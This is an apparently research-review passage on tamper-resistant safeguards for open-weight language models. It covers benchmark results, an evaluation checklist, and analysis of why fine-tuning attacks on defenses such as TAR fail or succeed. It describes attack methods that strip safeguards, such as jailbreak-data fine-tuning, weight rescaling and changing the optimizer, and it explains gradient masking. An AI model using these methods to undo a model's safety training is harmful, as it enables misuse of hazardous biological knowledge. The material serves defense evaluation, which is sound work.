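TamperBench measures the worst that a persistent attacker could do, while TamperTest measures the effects of a few fixed attacks. Neither set of scores is comparable with TAR's 35.2%.

### TamperBench: an attacker who tunes the settings

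TamperBench tested 21 models against nine attacks, with 40 trials for each pair, or 7,560 trials in total. An automatic evaluator scored the replies from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful of the trials that stayed within their 10% limit on lost general ability.

At least one attack on each of the 21 models, including the TAR model and four others with special defenses, raised harmfulness above 0.74. Fine-tuning that incorporates jailbreak prompts was usually the most damaging. The knowledge test had only 560 questions, so the scores compared against the 10% limit are somewhat noisy. For a model that scores 40%, the limit is a fall of four points, and the sampling error of a single score is about two points. Some trials may therefore have passed or failed by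 chance, but this could hardly explain why harmfulness rose above 0.74 in every model.

The result is less informative about TAR's main use, restricting knowledge, because TamperBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. A high harmfulness score does not show whether a knowledge-restricted model has regained the knowledge to give accurate answers. Tests by TAR's developers had already found it weak at protecting refusals, and the tests of PATCHER suggested the same.

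The versions of TAR and Booster that Hossain and colleagues tuned themselves gave some protection against a short, weak attack, but the full-strength attack broke all of them.

### TamperTest: ability during the attack

TamperTest measures each model at release and after every 100 steps of the attack. At step t, S(t) is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and C(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final score is

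$$\text{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

where T is the length of the attack and TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. Multiplying the two quantities gives a low score to a model that avoids hazardous answers only because it has stopped working.

TAR came last of the eleven models, with a score of 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161, which would also be last). Llama 3.1 8B, the undefended model that Dahlgren and Muhamed used for comparison, scored 0.316. It is slightly newer than Llama 3 8B, which TAR was built on, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

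Across the attacks, the TAR model got an average of 91.7% of the hazardous questions wrong and 14.4% of the general questions right. A model that guessed at random would get about 75% and 25%, giving it a TRI of about 0.19, higher than TAR's.

Scores this far below chance suggest that many of the replies contained no readable answer. If so, the model may have kept more general ability than the 14.4% score indicates, and more hazardous knowledge than the 8.3% score indicates. TAR's own tests avoid this problem because they compare the probabilities of the answer letters, which always produces a choice. But an attacker needs a model that writes usable replies, so the failure to write readable answers would still be an obstacle unless further training fixed it.

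The TAR model in this test is the one that Qi and colleagues had broken, so it probably predates the correction. The test also used the same attack settings for every model, so it does not show whether an attacker could have recovered the knowledge without destroying the model's general ability.

Small differences in TRI are weak evidence of a real difference between models. A Llama model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training, scored 0.321, 0.005 above the undefended model. Changing the attack's batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, and each test used only 100 questions.

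Fine-tuning tests also leave out an easier kind of misuse. As *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out, users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations without changing any weights.

### Judging a reported result

Qi and colleagues published a checklist for testing defenses. The following list combines their advice with what the two benchmarks add. A claim of tamper resistance is more convincing when:

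- **The researchers tuned the attack to the defended model.** Settings that work on an ordinary model may fail on a defended one for reasons that an attacker could easily fix. A fair test gives the attacker a stated number of trials and reports the best result.
- **They used several random seeds and reported the worst case.** Even five seeds are few. If an attack fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%.
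- **They held back whole families of attacks.** Twenty variations on one attack are not twenty independent tests. The held-back attacks should also play no part in improving the defense.
- **They kept the test data separate.** In the original RepNoise tests, 75.3% of the test examples had also appeared in the data used for training and attacks.
- **They attacked an undefended copy of the same model.** A different version of the model is a poor substitute.
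- **They measured general ability after the attack as well as before.** They should also read some of the replies to see whether they still make sense.
- **They tried more than one question format.** A model that looks ignorant in a multiple-choice test may still give the right answer in a conversation.
- **They stated which attacks the claim covers.** Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for the corrected TAR biosecurity model would say that it withstands most of the tested full-parameter attacks for 500 steps, with weaker protection against low-rank updates.

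## What adversarial training on inputs teaches about training on weights

Training against simulated fine-tuning attacks is modeled on an older defense for image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training finds such changes during training and teaches the network to label the altered images correctly. Researchers have studied this defense intensively since 2017, and its known failures suggest what to check when the attacker changes weights instead of pixels.

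### The two objectives

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. Here it is above TAR's objective:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{images:}\quad &\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]\\[4pt]
\text{weights:}\quad &\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)
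\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change to the pixels. The limit ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 and searched for the worst δ with projected gradient descent (PGD):

```
δ ← random change within the limit
repeat 7 times:
    δ ← δ + 2 · sign(∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y))
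    clip every entry of δ to between −8 and 8
θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)
```

An ordinary network labeled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 3.5% after a 20-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% after the attack.

The image attacker raises the same loss that the defender lowers. TAR's simulated attacker lowers a harmful loss that does not appear in the defender's objective. TAR also averages over a list of attacks, while the image objective uses the worst change within the limit.

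### When the outer gradient can ignore the attack

The last line of the image procedure treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the weights. Write δ*(θ) for the worst change. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta^*(\theta),y)=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\delta}$$

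The second term vanishes at a maximum inside the allowed region because ∂L/∂δ is zero there. It also vanishes at a maximum on the boundary, because δ* can only move along the boundary, where the loss is flat to first order. By Danskin's theorem, if the allowed set is closed and bounded, ∂L/∂θ is continuous, and the maximum is unique, then the gradient of the worst-case loss is ∂L/∂θ evaluated at δ*.

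Mądry and colleagues argued that stepping against the gradient at any one maximum would lower the worst-case loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a correction by Latorre and colleagues, who showed that such a step can raise the worst-case loss when the maximum is not unique. Suppose two changes to an image are equally harmful, and the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights are (1, 2) for one and (1, −2) for the other. With a small step size η, a step against the first gradient lowers the first loss by about 5η but raises the second by about 3η. A small step along (−1, 0) would lower both.

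PGD also finds only approximate maxima, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor inner solution can make the outer update misleading. For images, though, one run of PGD probably gets close to the worst loss that gradient methods can find. When Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points, the final losses clustered tightly.

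TAR's first-order approximation has the same form as the image update, since it treats the attack vector as a constant. Danskin's theorem would justify this if the attack vector maximized L_TR over a fixed set of allowed changes, but it doesn't. The inner loop stops after K steps, whether or not it has converged, and the attacker minimizes L_harm instead of maximizing L_TR. Even at the exact minimum of L_harm, the gradient of L_TR is generally nonzero, so the defender's true gradient also depends on how that minimum moves when θ changes.

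MLAC avoids the mismatch between losses by reversing the attacker's own loss, but a longer inner loop still doesn't make the first-order approximation more accurate. In the quadratic example, the exact gradient of the attacker's final loss is (1 − αh)ᴷ times the first-order gradient. Both shrink toward zero as K grows, but the exact gradient shrinks faster.

Removing all limits on the attacker would make the problem pointless. If δ can be any change to the weights, then

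$$\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta)=\max_{w}\mathcal{L}(w)$$

and the right-hand side doesn't contain θ. An attacker who can reach any weights gets the same result from every starting point. Image training limits the attacker with ε, while training on weights relies on the cost of getting from one set of weights to another, which K steps of simulated fine-tuning represent only roughly.

### Sudden failure after training on one-step attacks

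The image attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. After being trained on FGSM-altered images, Mądry and colleagues' larger network correctly labeled 95.1% of images altered by FGSM and 0.0% of those altered by PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that a random starting point could make one-step training work, but that the success was fragile. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent under a 50-step attack with ten restarts.

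| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| One step of size ε from a random start | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| One step of size 1.25ε from a random start | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| One step of size 2ε from a random start | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| Seven steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

In the failed runs, the network was reasonably robust for a while, then lost that robustness within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko, 2020) showed that random starts do not prevent it and help mainly by making the perturbations smaller. Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters.

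Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a collapse in which accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5% while robustness fell by about three quarters, so minimizing the loss would do little to reverse the collapse. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops. It prevented collapse in every run of a training method that otherwise collapsed half the time on CIFAR-10, but it did not work for plain FGSM training.

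Researchers have shown only part of this for weights. Booster and CTRAP simulate one harmful step, and Zloczower and colleagues found that longer attacks weaken both defenses. Booster is also sensitive to step size, as one-step image training is. When its simulated step was five times too long, it did worse than with no simulated step. But these experiments attacked finished models, so they could not reveal a sudden collapse during defensive training, and that part of the comparison with image training is still an analogy.

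This analogy is worth acting on because checking for a collapse takes little compute. Wong and colleagues could detect one with a five-step attack on one batch of images. A defender running TAR could attack ten intermediate checkpoints for 500 steps each, which would add about 9% to the estimated 13 hours of training. Watching the simulated attacks isn't enough, since TAR's refusal training looked nearly complete by that measure and most real attacks still succeeded.

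### Reusing the attacker's work

PGD with seven steps needs eight gradient calculations for each update to the network. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) removed nearly all of the extra computation. One backward pass through a network can produce gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so the method updates both on every pass. To let the attack build up over several steps, it trains on each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m.

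With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The network was 46.3% accurate under a 20-step attack with ten restarts, slightly better than the PGD-trained network's 45.5%. On unaltered images it was 86.0% accurate, about a point below the PGD-trained network.

How much time free training saved depended on the training setup. When Wong and colleagues added faster learning-rate schedules and lower-precision arithmetic, free training and PGD both took about 17 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy. Each pass through the data was eight times faster with free training, but it needed eight times as many passes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, still uses free training.

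In adversarial training on images, the attacker changes the pixels and the defender changes the weights, but they share a loss, so one backward pass computes both gradients. This central trick does not carry over to simulated fine-tuning attacks, where both sides change the weights, usually with different losses and on separate data. A defender could share the gradient by reversing the attacker's loss on the same batch, but would then give up the held-out text and bring back the instability of reversed cross-entropy.

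The broader idea of reusing an attack carries over from inputs to weights, and experiments on language models support it. PATCHER applies one attack vector to many defensive updates, and MUDMAN keeps training the same attacked copy while the original changes. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) similarly saves each image perturbation and continues from it in the next epoch. In all these methods, an old attack is useful only while the defended model stays close to the version the attack was made for.

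### Robustness to one kind of change

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against two kinds of attack, separately and together. One kind limits the change to each pixel, which allows small changes everywhere, and the other limits the total change, which allows large changes to a few pixels. They then let the attacker pick the more damaging kind for every image.

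The network trained on small changes everywhere scored 71.0% against those changes but 16.4% when the attacker could choose either kind of change. Under that same free choice, the network trained on concentrated changes scored 53.1%, and one trained on both kinds scored 61.1%. A single network that matched the specialist on each kind of attack could have reached 66.2%, so covering both kinds lowered the score by about five points.

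Tramèr and Boneh proved that the conflict can be unavoidable in a simple artificial task. One feature predicts the label strongly, and many others predict it weakly. An attack that makes a large change to a single feature can reverse the strong feature, while an attack that makes small changes to every feature can overwhelm the weak ones. No classifier can average below 50% error across the two attacks, and a classifier that ignores its input already has 50% error.

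The first half of this lesson has direct support for weights. For example, TAR trained only on full-parameter attacks and had uneven results against low-rank fine-tuning. The idea that covering several kinds of attack weakens protection against each is still only an analogy. In the best available comparison, adding a sequence attack to TAR's list also improved protection against the other attacks, though it may have reduced general ability. There is also less reason to expect an unavoidable trade-off between resisting full-parameter and low-rank attacks, because full-parameter fine-tuning can already reach any weights that low-rank fine-tuning can.

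In Tramèr and Boneh's work, training on whichever of two attacks was worse for each image gave only 1.7 points more than training on the average of both. For TAR, finding the worst of six attacks at every outer step would take roughly six times as many attack steps, which seems not worth it if the gain is similar. A network trained on both pixel noise and small rotations scored 65.7% when the attacker used one or the other, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend them. Developers should likewise test combinations of fine-tuning attacks, such as low-rank updates on unfamiliar text.

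### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can make a classifier appear robust because its gradients are a poor guide for an attacker, even though changes to the image that would fool it still exist. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value before classification. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to find an attack. A slightly larger change can still cross a rounding threshold and fool the classifier.

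Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly while staying within the original papers' limits on the attacker. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not rely on masking, and its accuracy stayed at 47%.

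One way to get past a defense that relies on rounding is to apply the straight-through estimator, which TAR uses for its meta-gradient, to the rounding operation. The resulting gradient is inaccurate at any one optimization step but often good enough over many.

A network can also learn to mask gradients during adversarial training without being designed to. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network to read handwritten digits under three kinds of attack. It learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which defeated small changes across the whole image and left the other two attacks with no gradient to follow. Its accuracy was only about 50% when the tests included attacks that do not use gradients.

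The same incentive exists when the attacker changes weights. The outer loop rewards any weights from which the simulated attack fails, whether the knowledge is gone or the attacker's optimizer is merely stuck. Some attacks on TAR show a long plateau followed by a rapid recovery, which would fit the second explanation. Masking may still be enough for a defender who only needs to exhaust the attacker's budget, provided that a different optimizer or learning rate doesn't get around it.

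One of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues list is an image attack that fails even with no limit on δ. Such an attack should always succeed, so if it fails, it needs improvement. This sign is especially relevant to weights, because unlimited fine-tuning should always succeed too, since an attacker with enough data could retrain the model from scratch. If a model seems to resist fine-tuning attacks of any length, the attack was probably badly chosen.

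### Where the comparison breaks down

Image attacks are limited to small changes because the altered image must still look the same to a person. A change of 8 in 255 is about 3% of a pixel's range. Fine-tuning has no comparable limit on how far the weights can move. The attacker wants a capable model at the end, but that only restricts how the model behaves.

Several defenses nevertheless limit simulated changes to the weights to a fixed radius. They build on sharpness-aware minimization, a 2020 method that trains a network to keep its loss low under the worst small change to its weights. VAA and SAM-unlearning search for similar worst-case changes to protect safeguards. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* removes the radius, but a real attacker can still train for longer than the simulated one.

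Fine-tuning can also add knowledge. An image attack exploits weaknesses the network already has and changes about 3,000 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. A fine-tuning attacker can change billions of weights and train on text the defender has never seen. Even if defensive training completely removed some knowledge, the attacker could teach it to the model again, and no result about input perturbations covers that case.

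Partial robustness also protects less against fine-tuning attacks than against adversarial images. A classifier that withstands attacks on 46% of images still classifies those images correctly. If 46% of fine-tuning attacks fail, the attacker can take the model produced by a successful attack and use it for every prompt.

### What scaling adds

Image classifiers remain far from fully robust, even when attacks are bounded. Pan's method reached 50.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27.2% on the 100-class CIFAR-100 under a standard suite of strong attacks, the best results among fast methods in that comparison. Fast methods train with limited compute, and other networks can score higher.

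Larger networks help with robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned only to predict one fixed class, while larger ones learned to classify attacked images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But that average covers random noise, masked regions and common image corruptions, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who optimizes against a particular network.

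Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed public data on adversarial training of language models that classify text. The compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much defensive compute, which is a slower increase than in pretraining compute. Canale also cites the original study's finding that attacks scale faster than adversarial training, so the slower increase doesn't show that defenders have the advantage.

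There seems to be no equivalent curve for simulated fine-tuning attacks. PATCHER cut attack success on AdvBench by about two thirds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but by only 38% on Llama3-8B. Those models come from different families, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

Another recent defense against input attacks uses more compute when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains in robustness from relatively little extra inference compute, and notes that adversarial training can harm performance on ordinary data. A company can use this defense on its own servers, but a developer who releases weights cannot make an attacker use the extra compute.

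## Telling removed capability from a disrupted optimizer

An attack on a defended model can fail for two reasons. The defense may have removed the ability the attacker wants, so the attacker would have to teach it to the model again. Or the ability may still be in the weights, but the defense disrupts the optimizer, so fine-tuning fails before it restores the ability. A defense can also do some of each.

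The difference matters when an attacker trains for longer than the simulated one or uses a different method. An attacker can get around a disrupted optimizer with a training setup that the defender didn't foresee, and a small dataset may be enough. Restoring a removed capability requires enough accurate text to teach the model the subject, and a better optimizer is a poor substitute. Both kinds of model could get the same score on a fixed 500-step test.

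### Two weights

A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the problem. It multiplies its input x by both, so its output is abx. The weights 1 and 1 give the same outputs as 100 and 0.01, so no test of the outputs could tell the two models apart.

Suppose the attacker wants the product to be 2 and lowers the loss ½(ab − 2)². The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}=(ab-2)\,b\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}=(ab-2)\,a$$

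With a step size of 0.1, two weights of 1 both move to 1.1. The product rises to 1.21, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.31. The same step size moves weights of 100 and 0.01 to 100.001 and 10.01. The product jumps to about 1,001 and the loss to about 499,000, and the next step takes the product to about 9 million.

An evaluator who tried only this step size would conclude that the second model resists fine-tuning. A much smaller step size reverses the ranking.

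| Released weights | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Product passes 1.9 after 7 steps | Product passes 1.9 after about 7,400 steps |
| 100 and 0.01 | Diverges | Product reaches 2.0 after 1 step |

The cause is curvature. At release, the largest curvature is the square of the larger weight, which is 1 for the first model and 10,000 for the second. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proves that a gradient step lowers the loss if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. For the second model, that limit is about 0.0002. The limit is only a rough guide, because the proof assumes a fixed bound on the curvature, and the curvature in this example changes as the weights move.

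Nguyen and colleagues also argue that a high condition number isn't enough to make harmful training slow, because training can still be fast if the gradients are large. The example supports this. The second model's condition number is 100 million, but nearly all of its gradient points in the steep direction, so one well-chosen step finishes the attack.

Difficulty in training therefore doesn't prove that an ability is missing. A model can also lack an ability and still learn it easily, as *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows with an even smaller model. The model's output is ax, the input x is either −1 or 1, and the correct answer is x itself. At a = 0 the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer, yet one gradient step of size 1 makes the model perfect. The step works because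 the input is already in the form the task requires, not because the model had an answer to recover.

The same researchers trained a small BERT model on a classification task and then scrubbed the ability out. The scrubbed model took 252 steps on average to relearn the task, while a model that had never trained on it took about 75. Missing knowledge can't explain why the scrubbed model was slower, so the scrubbing must have disrupted training. In one run, rescaling the scrubbed weights without changing any output cut the recovery time from 280 steps to 25. The comparison with the untaught model is imperfect because that model was also worse at the tasks the scrubbing was meant to preserve.

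### What the attacks on TAR suggest

The best evidence of disruption comes from the version of TAR that skipped Random Mapping. It still had much of the hazardous knowledge before the attacks, but fine-tuning on hazardous text made it worse at hazardous questions, so removal during defensive training can't explain the whole result. This version resisted the attacks about as well as the full TAR model, so disruption probably accounts for much of the full model's resistance too.

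The attacker's loss supports the same conclusion, since it stayed above 7 throughout the 1,000-step attack by Tamirisa and colleagues. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology could still predict English grammar and common words, so its loss on a biology text would be far lower. The attacked copy had lost its basic command of language, at least on this kind of text. But a copy in that state can't express hazardous facts even if they remain in its weights, so the loss can't be used to tell whether TAR also removed them.

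The near-maximum output entropy early in the same attack also suggests a disrupted optimizer rather than removed capability, because a working language model would learn within a few steps that some words are much more common than others. But nearly uniform outputs don't show what the earlier layers still encode.

After about 500 steps, results varied widely with the order of the data. If the model had to learn the subject from scratch, its progress should depend mostly on how much text it had read and less on the order. The large differences look more like the effect of an obstacle that some runs get past and others don't. This evidence is weaker because it comes only from the loss, which could fall because the model was becoming fluent again without regaining any hazardous knowledge.

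TAR models had low general ability after failed attacks, while models with many other defenses did not. This again suggests disruption, because a model that has lost only one subject should still be able to answer questions about history or law. Unlike a collapse objective, TAR doesn't explicitly train for this damage. However, Tamirisa and colleagues do not give the general scores after attack, and a model could lose both its hazardous knowledge and everything else.

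These observations make a disrupted optimizer a better explanation than removed capability for why attacks on TAR fail. They do not show how much hazardous knowledge an attacker would find after overcoming the disruption.

### Looking inside the defended models

In a 2026 study of convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights and gradients of TAR and several other defended models. They first checked for the large imbalance seen in the two-weight example. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions, and a model whose defense worked by inflating curvature should have some very large ones. The largest were only about 15, and the overall pattern closely matched that of the original Llama model.

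The defended models often had larger gradients than usual at the start of an attack, so vanishing gradients at release don't explain the resistance either. Three other defenses later entered a region where the gradients were small and the loss stopped changing, but the paper doesn't report this for TAR.

Rosati and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the defenses make the harmful loss flat in the directions that matter to the attacker. Ordinary-sized steps then achieve little, and steep directions elsewhere prevent the attacker from taking much larger steps. They inferred this from weights and gradients, so they tested it by changing the attack.

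Rescaling the defended weights increased the curvature without changing the outputs. An attack that had left TAR at 30.2% after 510 steps then reached 51.0% on average in about 70 steps, although at least one run diverged. The result fits a disrupted optimizer, since rescaling adds no knowledge. But rescaling also cut the attack on an undefended model from 100 steps to 20. Raising the learning rate had already broken TAR in about as many steps as rescaling did, so rescaling may have acted much like a higher learning rate.

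One of the three optimizers that account for curvature raised TAR's accuracy to 62% in under 90 steps, while the other two never got it above about 30%. Larger batches did not weaken most of the defenses, which suggests that noisy gradients are not the main cause of their resistance.

Even an accuracy above 60% does not prove that the TAR-trained model had kept the knowledge. The undefended Llama-3.1 model in the same study began at 48.2% and also rose above 60% during the attack. The models must have learned something new from the fine-tuning, either about biology or about answering this kind of question.

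Prompts offer another way to look for hidden knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that TAR and RMU were robust to changes in the prompt, while adding filler text brought another unlearned model back to 57.3% accuracy. The models' written answers generally agreed with the probabilities they gave to each option, so there was little sign that formatting errors were hiding knowledge. This is evidence against a superficial block on TAR's outputs, but it can't rule out a deeper one, because prompts don't change the weights and some knowledge may become usable only after further training.

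There seems to be no published study of whether the hidden states of a TAR model still contain the blocked facts.

### Who bears the cost of disruption

Disrupting the optimizer makes an attack harder even if the model keeps the hazardous knowledge. But a failed attack is evidence only about the optimizers and learning rates that failed, not that the model lacks the knowledge. The extra work may also fall mainly on the first attacker to succeed, who can publish settings that work against other models with the same defense, and can do so without sharing any hazardous text.

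Disruption can also affect honest users if their training data includes forget-set material. Biologists could find this hard to avoid, because several of the simulated attacks used to train the biosecurity model fine-tuned it on ordinary cell biology text. A laboratory's fine-tuning on its own papers might closely resemble one of those attacks.

In the economics test that Tamirisa and colleagues ran, the biosecurity model gained five points, which is the main evidence that TAR had not made it untrainable in general. But economics is far from biology, and fine-tuning on genetics or medicine would be a better test for the users most at risk.

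The economics test also gives some evidence for removal, because harmless training can revive knowledge that survives in the weights. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues unlearned particular examples from image classifiers and then fine-tuned only on the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. By contrast, the TAR model's accuracy on hazardous questions rose by only two points after the economics training, so any surviving knowledge was not easy to revive, at least at that test's low learning rate.

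### Models that never learned the subject

Developers can avoid the question of what knowledge survives by leaving the subject out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents containing terms associated with biological threats, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter discarded 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. A two-stage version of the filter, which sends flagged documents to a small classifier, used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

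The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times the resistance of existing defenses added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged but quickly undid Circuit Breakers. The team did not test TAR, which they considered too expensive and delicate. They cited earlier findings that TAR resisted attacks poorly and damaged other abilities.

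If missing knowledge is the main obstacle, an attacker needs good data more than a clever optimizer. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

Even with filtering, the models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Adding Circuit Breakers reduced this problem, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a relevant passage in the prompt. Filtering also seems less suited to preventing tendencies such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, which do not depend on a small set of precise facts. The experiments used fairly weak models without chat training and measured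 knowledge with proxy questions.

Even here, some of the resistance may come from the optimizer. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rescaled weights in the filtered and unfiltered models, again without changing any output, and fine-tuned each version for 293 steps. The table gives percent accuracy on biology questions, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
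|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |

The slowed unfiltered model is a full-size version of the two-weight example. It was trained on all the biology text that the filter would have removed, but after the attack it scored slightly lower on held-out questions than the filtered model. An evaluator who looked only at that score could easily conclude that the unfiltered model had less knowledge of biology.

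Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once scaling is taken into account. That conclusion is stronger than these results support. The faster filtered model was still six points behind the ordinary unfiltered model on held-out questions, and speeding up the unfiltered model as well might widen the gap. A six-point gap is weak evidence with only three runs, but 293 steps are also too few to show what happens over 10,000.

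Rosati and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning attacks with larger batches succeeded against a filtered model at a learning rate that had failed with smaller ones. They suggested that the model's gradients might be misleading. But larger batches also expose the model to more text at each step, so it may instead have learned the subject faster.

### Tests for an evaluator

The most useful test distinguishes knowledge added by the attack from knowledge already in the model. The evaluator divides a set of unrelated facts in two, fine-tunes the model on one half and tests it on the other. If accuracy on the second half recovers, those facts were probably still in the weights, since the fine-tuning text didn't contain them. Running the same test on a model never trained on the subject shows how much of the improvement comes from better guessing or familiarity with the question format.

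If accuracy doesn't return, the ability may be gone or the optimizer may still be stuck. Other tests help to distinguish the two.

| Test | Result that favors disruption | Result that favors removal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare learning speed with an untaught model | The defended model learns more slowly | Both learn at about the same speed | The models may differ in general ability |
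| Change the optimizer or learning rate but keep the data | Some settings restore accuracy quickly | Accuracy stays low under every setting | The evaluator can't try every setting |
| Add more text on the subject but keep the optimizer | Extra text makes little difference | Accuracy rises steadily with the amount of text | Extra text usually means more training steps |
| Fine-tune on harmless text | Hazardous accuracy returns | Hazardous accuracy stays low | The text may contain hazardous material, or the training may be too gentle |
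| Track the loss, gradients and curvature | The loss stalls or jumps while the model is still bad at predicting the text | The loss falls normally but answers about untrained facts stay wrong | These measurements do not identify which facts survive |
| Measure general ability after the attack | The model fails at most tasks | The model fails only on the blocked subject | A badly chosen attack can damage any model |
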